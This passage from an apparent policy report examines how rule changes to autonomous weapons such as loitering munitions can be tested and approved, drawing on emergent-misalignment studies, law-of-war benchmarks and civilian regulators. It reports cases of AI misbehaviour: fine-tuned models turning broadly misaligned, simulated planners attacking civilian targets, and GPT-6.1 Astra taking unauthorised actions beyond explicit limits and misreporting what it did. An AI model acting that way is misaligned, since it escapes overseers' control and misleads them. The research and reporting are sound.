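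Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many characters from the text they first train on, including malicious ones. Imitating a malicious character makes it easier for a model to produce the bad answers in the new data, but the model also takes on the character's other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on a model's internal activity. When the researchers blocked a small set of patterns in that activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the first set of patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned.

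If this account is right, a recogniser trained only on labelled images should not develop emergent misalignment, because it has no characters to imitate. Retraining it is more likely to cause ordinary regressions, such as mistaking more lorries for tanks.

A rule change can make some of a mission planner's training data incorrect. After change A, training on an old example that approves a strike 700 metres from a hospital would teach the planner to break the new rule. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples and found misalignment once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was wrong. Training on outdated strike plans may do less harm than training on deliberately bad medical advice, because the plans were lawful when written. Engineers should still relabel or remove such examples before they retrain the planner.

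Changes that loosen the rules carry a different risk, because engineers may have to train the model to approve actions it previously learned to refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that if a defence ministry fine-tuned a model to refuse less often, the model could end up deceiving its users. They offer this as a hypothetical and did not test it.

### Limiting the damage from retraining

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. They saved copies of each model during a 40-step training run and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In the seven runs where the model eventually became misaligned, this copy had learned 93% of the task on average, and 75% in the worst case. For GPT-4o, where they could not save intermediate copies, they made each training step much smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and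 kept 97.7% of the task performance.

However, they tested each copy on only 720 answers. Even 720 faultless answers would only rule out failure rates above about 0.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried several training schedules and found no successful run that was better aligned without fitting the training examples less closely. The two results are compatible if stopping early works partly because the model learns less of the task. Stopping early might then be a poor choice for a weapon, because the hardest cases, such as a tank parked beside an ambulance, could be among those it has not learned.

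Kaczér and colleagues compared several safeguards that engineers can apply during training. They also tested whether each safeguard would let a model learn a rule that contradicts an old one. For this test they used arithmetic with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might mean "multiply". Each result in the table comes from a single training run.

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers after training on harmful legal advice | Correct answers with changed symbols |
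|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 30.0% |
| Penalty for answering differently from the old model | 2.2% | 0% |
| Penalty for changes in internal activity | 26.8% | 29.4% |
| Adding an "evil" pattern to internal activity during training | 1.0% | 34.9% |
| Telling the model during training that it is evil | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Mixing in 5% of randomly chosen good examples | 2.3% | 28.5% |
| Mixing in 5% of specially selected good examples | 0.8% | 36.1% |

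Engineers add an evil pattern during training so that the model can fit the bad examples without becoming worse itself, then remove the pattern afterwards. This safeguard and the selected good examples each cut misalignment by about 95% on average across the four kinds of harmful training.

Penalising a model for answering differently from its old version suppressed misalignment well but prevented the model from learning the changed symbols at all. The model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, which it could not do before. So this penalty might suit an update that teaches the planner about a new type of vehicle, but it could block change B, which forbids the planner from attacking vehicles it has learned to attack on sight. Engineers might choose the penalty because it keeps the new version close to the approved one, and then find that the planner still follows the old rule.

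No safeguard worked best in every setting. Adding the evil pattern during reinforcement learning made a small model's accuracy on mathematics fall from 66% to 38% instead of rising to 91%. On GPT-4.1, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) got better results by adding the model's reports about itself to the training data than by adding ordinary good examples or telling the model that it was evil. The largest amount tested increased the number of training examples by 50%. The paper also discusses a known weakness of telling a model that it is evil, since similar instructions can bring the bad behaviour back later.

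Engineers can also try to repair a model after it has been damaged. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to the original fault. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully fallen to their original levels by the end of retraining. Changing the internal activity of the model trained on financial advice was less effective, reducing its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%.

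Some warning signs appear before ordinary tests find a problem. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity they associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Testers could use such predictions to decide which questions to ask first.

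*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a test design that an army could adapt when retraining a planner. It pairs each harmful set of training data with a harmless one, and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after training, along with ability, coherence and refusals. The army could train one copy of its planner on the new rule and another on the same amount of neutral military text. If both copies got worse at recognising protected buildings, retraining itself would be the likely cause. If only the copy trained on the new rule got worse, the engineers should look at the examples of that rule.

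### Editing the weights directly

In fine-tuning, the examples determine which weights change. Engineers can instead calculate a change to particular weights to try to alter one fact or habit and nothing else. This seems ideal for change A, because they would only need to replace "500 metres" with "1,000 metres" inside the planner.

To check such an edit, testers would have to ask the planner for the new distance and also test whether it applied that distance to cases nobody had mentioned. Suppose two hospitals are 1,800 metres apart. The point halfway between them is 900 metres from each, so the old rule allowed an attack there and the new one forbids it. A planner could correctly output "1,000 metres" when asked and still send the munition to that point. Testers would also have to confirm that the distances around schools and places of worship had not changed.

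*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports an edit to a military language model that changed one general behaviour by 66.5 percentage points, while scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. That side effect is modest, though the average could include a large fall on one task. The edit also changed a general habit, whereas a change to a rule about distances has to carry over to the rule's consequences, such as the closed point between the hospitals. For now, an authority has no good reason to treat an edited model more leniently than a retrained one.

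### Supplying a limit as a number

Engineers can avoid changing the weights if they plan for rule changes when they first train the component. They could train a route planner by reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated missions, each with a different no-strike distance that the planner receives as an input. An operator could then make change A by entering 1,000 metres, without changing the weights the authorities approved.

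How well the planner follows a new distance limit depends on which limits it practised in training. If they ranged from 300 to 1,500 metres, it has learned to handle limits like 1,000. It has no experience of 3,000 metres, and might treat that as 1,500 or behave unpredictably. Testers can investigate this by leaving some limits out of the training, for example those from 900 to 1,100 metres and those above 1,500. If the planner rarely breaks limits in the missing middle range but often breaks those above 1,500, the approval should cover only limits up to 1,500 metres.

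A planner of this kind still follows the limit only because it has learned to, so a rule layer should check its output. The method also works only for limits the designers anticipated, so it would not help with change B.

### Knowing the law of war and applying it

Language models offer more freedom, because an officer can write almost any rule in plain words. Whether a model will follow the rule depends partly on whether it already understands the law of war, and tests of that understanding give very different results depending on how the questions are asked.

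Models are best at refusing openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with unlawful acts, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. The unlawful aim was obvious in these prompts, but a planner is more likely to receive a lawful order that it could carry out unlawfully.

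Models also do well on multiple-choice questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 three-option questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The 20 models tested scored between 81.1% and 95.4% and rarely refused to answer. They were better at spotting relevant facts than at weighing competing considerations. Johns and colleagues say that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use, since the test leaves out deception, uncertain sensors and long plans.

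The results are much worse when models have to write a plan. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *WARBENCH* (2026), nine models planned operations in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law of war in 92% of the decisions where a legal limit applied. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these places were protected.

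Models that failed to mention a legal limit also tended to break it, so Li and colleagues think most violations happened because the model did not recognise that a rule applied. This is another form of the predicate problem. Three of the nine language models tested also scored the plans, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the large models' scores may be somewhat too high.

Li and colleagues also compressed the small models to make them faster, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% in one model and by more than 60% in the other two, although nobody had changed a rule or added a training example. Compression did more damage to legal compliance than many rule changes would, yet an engineer might describe it as a technical adjustment to fit the planner onto the munition's computer. Even after compression, the fastest model took an average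 of 17 seconds to reach a decision, during which a munition travelling at 30 metres per second would fly about half a kilometre.

A model's decisions may also become less cautious as a conflict goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three models chose military actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Their average tolerance for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing a model with one question at a time would not reveal this rise.

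### Whether a model follows a changed rule

Knowing the usual rule can be a disadvantage when the rule changes. In one *ARMOR 2025* question on self-defence, the correct answer is that soldiers may use more force than the attacker did, within limits. A commander could order soldiers to use no more force than the attacker, to avoid escalation. A model following that order would have to give an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. Johns and colleagues tested what models know unaided, so a model's score measures how well it remembers the standing rule and is little evidence of whether it would follow the new order.

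Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose change A is added to the planner's instructions as a sentence, and testers check 1,000 proposed strikes. In 40 of them, the target is between 500 and 1,000 metres from a hospital, so the correct answer has changed from yes to no. A planner that ignored the new sentence but made no other mistakes would still be right 96% of the time. Testers therefore need to score those 40 cases separately and compare the planner's answers with and without the new sentence.

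A planner is also less likely to follow every rule when there are many of them. If it follows each of 20 rules 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all 20 only about 82% of the time. Officers who add a rule after every incident could therefore make the planner less reliable overall, even if each rule is sensible. The extra text may also change how the model applies the old rules, so testers should repeat the tests of those rules whenever someone adds a new one.

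A second language model could check each plan against the written policy. Officers could then replace the policy without retraining the checker. Johns and colleagues suggest training small models on their questions for a similar task. Checking a plan is probably easier than writing one, but the small models' results in *WARBENCH* are a reason to test any such checker thoroughly, particularly after compressing it.

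### GPT-6.1 Astra and written limits

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

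The model had improved in other ways, and this may be connected to the problem. OpenAI had wanted it to stop giving up on difficult tasks, and it did become more persistent. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. This trade-off would matter for change C, because a persistent planner that received no answer from the operator might look for another way to finish its mission when it should keep waiting.

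Britain's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. It sometimes continued even after the testers had told it explicitly that anything not on their list was off limits, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some cases the model identified an action as outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, for example because it classed the action as harmless.

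The small models in *WARBENCH* seemed to miss the rules they broke, whereas GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke a limit it had read and understood. Clearer written rules would help with the first kind of failure but perhaps not the second. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so the figures do not predict how often the released version would break such limits.

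An army that relies on written limits therefore has to retest them whenever its supplier changes the model, even if the wording stays the same. OpenAI found this regression itself and held the model back. Another supplier might not look for it, or might consider the new version's greater ability worth the risk.

### Comparing the ways to change a rule

The table compares the methods by speed, reliability and how much of the earlier evidence about the changed component survives.

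| Method | Speed | Reliability in experiments | Earlier evidence about the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Short training, long retesting | Can reverse an old rule, but may change unrelated behaviour | Weak until testers compare the two versions |
| Editing weights | Potentially quick, with the same retesting | One behaviour changed greatly with small average losses elsewhere; little evidence on rules | As weak as after retraining |
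| A number as an input | Immediate | Depends on the range of values in training | Strong for values that testers have already covered |
| A written rule | Immediate | Varies greatly between models, and newer ones can be worse | Skills probably survive; obedience to the new text needs testing |

For change A, a number is clearly the best choice if the designers have provided an input for it. Change B needs new training no matter how the army writes the rule. For change C, the army should rely on a rule layer rather than use a sentence to tell the planner to wait.

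No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published results that compare an autonomous weapon's behaviour before and after a change to its rules. Some may be keeping such results secret, since an enemy could learn from them which targets the weapon handles badly. The closest public experiments tested language models on written questions and simulated crises, without live sensors or munitions in flight. An army can use these experiments to decide which failures to look for, but not to work out how often its own weapon would fail.

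## How civilian regulators approve systems that keep changing

Armed forces publish little about how their weapons behave after an update, but civilian regulators have dealt with updates to medical software, cars and aircraft for years. Some now approve certain changes in advance. An army could do the same for a loitering munition with a predetermined change plan, which specifies the approved changes and the tests each must pass.

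### Medical devices: three parts of a plan

American manufacturers normally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its device every few months would have to keep applying. In 2022 Congress therefore let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

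The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. The agency wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every device will get the same changes.

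The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. Manufacturers keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks in advance. They compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against a series of small losses like the one in the theatre reviews example. If a change fails and they cannot fix the problem, they record the failure and do not release the change.

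In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change might affect another, and considers their combined effect. The assessment has to cover the hardware and any other software that the changes could affect.

The plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. It also should not, in general, change the "indications for use", which are the conditions and patients the device is authorised for. The FDA considers most such changes too hard to judge in advance. It is more willing to accept retraining on new data of the same kind, compatibility with another scanner, or a claim about a subgroup of the original patients based on better data that have become available. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally in breach of the law and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

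The current edition of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts.

An army that copied the 2024 protocol would need a stricter rule on repeated tests. The FDA lets a manufacturer repeat a test if it traces the failure to something outside the plan. This is reasonable when a cable has come loose, but a programme under time pressure could find such a cause after every failure. An update that fails on 1% of flights has a 5% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure, and a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The army should therefore report every attempt to the approving authority, including those it considers invalid.

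### Few plans, and little evidence about results

Most manufacturers do not use these plans. Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, and *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reports them for 10% of 295 clearances in 2025. These two counts total more than 43 plans, so the researchers must have identified devices or plans differently.

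Nobody seems to have published a count of the changes that manufacturers have made under their plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one change in detail, though some of its authors work for the manufacturer. The software, Fibresolve, examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those data are missing, the software uses version 1.

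The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by ten percentage points or more. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two.

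This is a useful model of a controlled update, but an army could not adopt the ten-point margin. Suppose the munition's recogniser clears 99.9% of civilian lorries. A new version that cleared 90% would be within the margin but would mistake 100 times as many lorries for tanks. The army would also have to keep adding new test images, as the Pentagon's test manual advises, instead of reusing the same 300 cases.

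Evidence about what happens to patients is weaker still. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The review concluded that the FDA's reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. A gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. The plans therefore show that a regulator will approve future versions, but there is little evidence yet on whether those versions serve patients as well as separately approved ones.

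### Cars: an identification number for each approval

Most countries outside North America approve a type of car, and the approval then covers every car of that type. This became harder to manage once manufacturers began adding functions wirelessly to cars already on the road. According to Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, UN Regulation 156 is meant to ensure that a car's software complies with its type approval and continues to do so. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021).

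Authorities first audit the manufacturer's system for managing updates and then assess the vehicle type. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that the manufacturer must keep up-to-date proof of the software installed on each type of vehicle, using an identification number called an RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of a UN regulation. For example, the software covered by Regulation 79, on steering, has an R79SWIN. Inspectors can read the number from the car. A document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* says that every approval assessed during an update needs such a number, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

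Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether it would:

- alter any of the values that the authority used to define or approve a system;
- add, alter or switch on a function that was absent or inactive when the authority approved the car;
- make the approval documents inaccurate, or leave the car outside the conditions covered by its test results.

If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to extend the approval or get a new one, and change the identification number. If a repair changes nothing relevant to the approval, the manufacturer can keep the old number.

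Weapons could use this system almost unchanged. A munition could carry a separate number for each of its five approvals, so a new recogniser would change the number for the legal review but not the one for handling safety. Before launch, soldiers could check the numbers against a list of those currently valid. This would help when one army lends munitions to another, because the borrower could see at once that the rules file came from elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators were still discussing in May 2026 whether to extend the numbers to separately approved components. An army would want this because several weapons may share one recogniser.

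The numbers depend on the car maker answering the three questions honestly and competently. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a delay has a reason to decide that an update affects nothing. An army could reduce this risk by having its own engineers check a random sample of the answers.

### Aircraft: minor and major changes

Aviation regulators sort changes by their effect. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that matters to its airworthiness. Every other change is major. In Europe, a design company that holds the right approval can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves most major ones. For a major change that is also "significant", the company generally has to meet the standards in force when it applies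 for approval, even if the original aircraft met older ones.

A very short edit can be major under this test. Change A replaces one number, but if the larger circles closed most of a town, they would appreciably affect how the munition operates. An army could let engineers at a regional headquarters approve minor changes, as the design companies do, provided that an independent auditor checks how the engineers classify changes.

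Aviation regulators can also order changes that the company did not ask for. When a regulator finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive that identifies the affected aircraft, the work required and the deadline. Aircraft that miss the deadline are not allowed to fly. A directive resembles a new rule of engagement more closely than a medical plan does, because the authority imposes the change and specifies what happens to aircraft that do not have it yet. An order for change A could likewise forbid launching a munition after midnight if it still had the 500-metre distance.

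EASA has so far been cautious about learned components, starting with models that developers train before approval and then freeze. Its March 2024 concept paper excludes systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. An engineer can therefore propose a retrained model as a new version, but Europe has no established route for approving an aircraft component that keeps changing itself.

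### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to many products. The provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

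*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. A provider might write "the recogniser may learn further types of vehicle" and then claim that it had foreseen every type. Reviewers cannot judge a change from a sentence like that. The FDA's approach is a better model for weapons because it requires specific changes with tests attached.

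Specialists disagree about how far European law already allows such plans for medical devices. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, regard the AI Act as already permitting them, but Afdideh and colleagues find no current European equivalent of the American procedure. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to add such plans to the law on medical devices. Regulators have little practical experience that could settle the disagreement, because a law adopted in July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028.

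The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it imposes no duty on the army that owns the munition. A European drone maker that sold the same recogniser to farmers would have to comply for the civilian version. The army could ask to see the compliance paperwork, but it would cover recognising tractors and crops rather than military targets.

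### The CrowdStrike failure

A new data file can make a system fail even when the program that reads it is unchanged, which is a risk if an army treats the munition's rules file as data that needs no approval. The American security company CrowdStrike makes a program that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can stop the whole computer. The company often sends this program small content files that describe new forms of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files caused one of the largest computer failures in history. It disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

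CrowdStrike's own analysis, published the following month, traced the failure to a miscount. The content files could contain conditions for 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never read it. The new file was the first to require a specific 21st value, and the program crashed when it tried to read one that did not exist. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it was also written to expect 21 values.

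The fault had been in the program for months before harmless-looking data triggered it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program could not delay content files, so they received this one when everyone else did.

The munition could fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose its file format allows only three digits for the hospital distance, and the program drops the last digit of "1,000". The munition would then stay 100 metres away, so an order to keep it farther from hospitals would let it strike 400 metres closer than before. Engineers who had tested only distances from 300 to 900 metres would not have seen this error.

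DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lets developers verify a data file separately from the program, but only after they have shown that the program handles every permitted file correctly and copes with faulty ones. The same condition makes sense for any rules file on a weapon. The weapon should also be designed not to attack if its rule layer crashes or cannot read the file.

### An illustrative plan for change A

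Change A probably needs no new legal review if the distance is a setting, but a literal reading of the American directive leaves some doubt. A predetermined change plan could remove that doubt before the order arrives. The plan here has the FDA's three parts, and its numbers are invented.

The plan's description would let the army set the no-strike distance around mapped medical buildings to any whole number of metres from 500 to 1,500. Only the headquarters that raised the distance could lower it again, and never below the 500 metres in the legal opinion. The map, the recogniser and the way the munition measures distance would stay the same. The plan would apply only while the circles closed at most 40% of the mission area, on the assumption that the original testers never flew with more of it closed.

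That last limit can restrict the distance more than the permitted range does. In a mission area of 100 square kilometres with ten hospitals whose circles do not overlap, the circles would close about 31% of the area at 1,000 metres and 71% at 1,500 metres. The plan would therefore allow a maximum of about 1,130 metres there, even though 1,500 is within its range.

The protocol would have six steps:

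1. A program compares the old and new files and rejects the new one if anything except the distance has changed.
2. Engineers load the file onto a real munition on the ground and read the distance back from its rule layer.
3. They present simulated targets on both sides of the new limit at every mapped hospital. With the 30-metre allowance for position errors, the layer must block a target at a measured distance of 1,029 metres and may permit one at 1,031.
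4. They replay stored missions under the original, the latest and the new distance. The new one must not permit any strike that the original would have blocked.
5. They confirm that the munition can still reach a safe field to crash in from anywhere it is allowed to fly.
6. They load the file onto ten munitions and repeat the ground checks before they update the other 390.

The impact assessment would weigh the greater protection of hospitals against longer flights, attacks on more distant targets in poorer light, and the enemy's incentive to park tanks just inside the new circles. It would also cover other changes that reduce open ground, such as wider circles around schools, because two changes could each stay under 40% but together exceed it.

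The medical guidance's response to a failed test would not work for the army. A manufacturer whose update fails can usually go on selling the old version, which is still authorised. If the army kept the 500-metre file, or restored it after a faulty update, the munition could attack targets that the new order forbids. The plan should say that, until an update passes, the army may not launch the munition anywhere it could reach a target within 1,000 metres of a hospital.

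AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built to supervise updates to medical AI, judges the new version and the version in service separately, so it can reject the new one and also raise an alarm about the one in service. In a simulated series of 11 assessments of a model that predicts sepsis, AEGIS did both when badly corrupted data reduced the new model's sensitivity to 42.8%. The researchers had engineered the corruption to produce this result, so the test shows that the decision rules work as designed, but not how well they would handle an unexpected failure.

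### Why changes B and C are harder to approve in advance

Change B, the switch to hostile intent, fits the plan poorly because nobody has a basis for setting its pass marks at the original approval. The munition has no recogniser of intent then, and engineers have no footage to train one. The plan could promise to "add a recogniser of hostile intent", but an authority that accepted this would be approving a component it had never seen. If hostile intent alone is enough for an attack, the change also makes a third force's vehicles possible targets, much as a new indication would extend a medical device to new patients.

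Developers could build and test the intent recogniser from the start and leave it switched off. The authority would then approve two complete modes, and change B would mean selecting the second. This would cost more at the beginning and help only if somebody guessed the coming rule correctly. Freyer and colleagues raise the same difficulty for medical plans, which cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies.

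Change C could fit if the munition already had a reliable radio link, a tested waiting state and trained operators, and the army only had to switch off the autonomous mode. It would not fit if the munition had no link, because the new hardware, new software states and new task for people would amount to a different system, and no short list of tests written beforehand could cover them.

Retraining for tanks covered in tyres is a better candidate than either, since it resembles the retraining that the FDA accepts. The camera, the kind of target and the purpose stay the same. The army could require the retrained system to recognise at least 95% of disguised tanks and to mistake at most one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, with separate limits for the types of civilian vehicle most likely to resemble disguised tanks. The army need not know the exact disguise in advance, but the authority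 would have to decide how unusual a disguise could be before the plan no longer applied.

### What is different about weapons

Unlike the diseases that medical software detects, an enemy studies the software and adapts to defeat it, so even tests with strict pass marks may measure the wrong thing soon after the authority approves the plan. A plan for retraining the recogniser should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, or sooner if the enemy adopts a countermeasure that the tests did not include. The American military rule on "material change" would still apply to anything outside the plan.

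Secrecy also removes the safeguard of public disclosure. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, the tests and the performance required, so that doctors and patients can see what may change. Even in medicine, Eglovitch reports, only 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined included all four of the elements they looked for. An army could not publish its plan for change A, because an enemy would learn how close to a hospital it could safely park. Reviewers with security clearance could read the plan instead, but few outsiders could find a mistake in it.

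Armies also have much less data for detecting when an approved change has gone wrong. Afdideh and colleagues tested how well AEGIS could detect that patients came from a different hospital. It often failed with batches of 25 patients, but with batches of at least 500 it detected every shift at a threshold that produced no false alarms. A large hospital may treat 500 patients in a few weeks. An army might need years to launch 500 munitions in one region, and many of them would send back no data. AEGIS also detects only changes in the input data, so it would miss a change in the correct decision for the same pictures, which is what happens when the rules change.

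The FDA neither makes nor uses the devices it approves, and it can take legal action against a manufacturer that ignores a plan. But the authority that approves a munition usually belongs to the same ministry that wants to use it. During a war, the official who should reject an update that failed its tests may answer to a minister whose soldiers are asking for it. A ministry could give the decision to a tester outside the chain of command that requested the change, and require a named senior official to sign any exception. Each exception should cover one version for a fixed number of days, so that a munition that failed its tests does not stay in service long after the emergency.

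## What armed forces do when a fielded weapon is changed

The best public evidence on updating a weapon in wartime comes from the Patriot, an American air defence system. In automatic mode, it fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. In 1991 a software correction reached one battery a day too late. In 2003, after a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft, commanders changed a firing procedure within days. Their crews then shot down another friendly aircraft under the new procedure.

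### Dhahran, 1991: the correction that came a day late

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, traced the failure to a timing error in the battery's computer. The computer counted tenths of a second from startup and lost a little precision when it converted the count into seconds. The error grew from 0.03 seconds after eight hours to 0.34 seconds after 100. The radar used the time to predict where an approaching missile would be next, so after 100 hours it was searching 687 metres from the right place.

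Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The fault, harmless in the original use, became dangerous when the system ran for that long.

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Army's Patriot office receives Israeli data showing the error after eight hours |
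| 16 February | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 February | It warns users that "very long run times" can affect targeting |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The Army took five days to correct and release the software, and ten more to deliver it. Officials told GAO that delivery took that long because they had to arrange air and ground transport during a war. The chronology includes no wait for legal, safety or policy approval, so the Dhahran case shows that a late update can lead to deaths, but not that reviews caused the delay. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, that specialists gave the correction low priority because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long.

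The soldiers could have avoided the error without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have left the battery off for about 0.3% of the time. But the warning sent on 21 February, four days before the attack, did not specify what counted as a very long run, although the Israeli data implied that the radar would lose Scuds after about 20 hours. Telling crews then to restart every eight hours could have protected the battery.

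Even with the right time, the Patriot battery might have missed the Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the evidence did not support the Patriot manager's claim of success against 70% of Iraqi Scuds. A prompt correction would therefore have saved at most 28 lives, and perhaps none.

The U.S. Army could change software quickly. It modified the Patriot missile system's software six times during the Gulf War, although each installation shut a battery down for at least an hour or two. The Army was worse at collecting the data that would reveal a fault. American commanders refused to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, and the Army learned of the Patriot's timing error only because Israeli units had used recorders. An army whose loitering munitions send back no data would also have difficulty finding faults.

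### Friendly aircraft, 2003: a new procedure and another loss

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed without warning the crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because programmers had based it on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

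The Patriot crew obeyed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also concluded this and found no negligence. The British inquiry blamed the rules themselves for being too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

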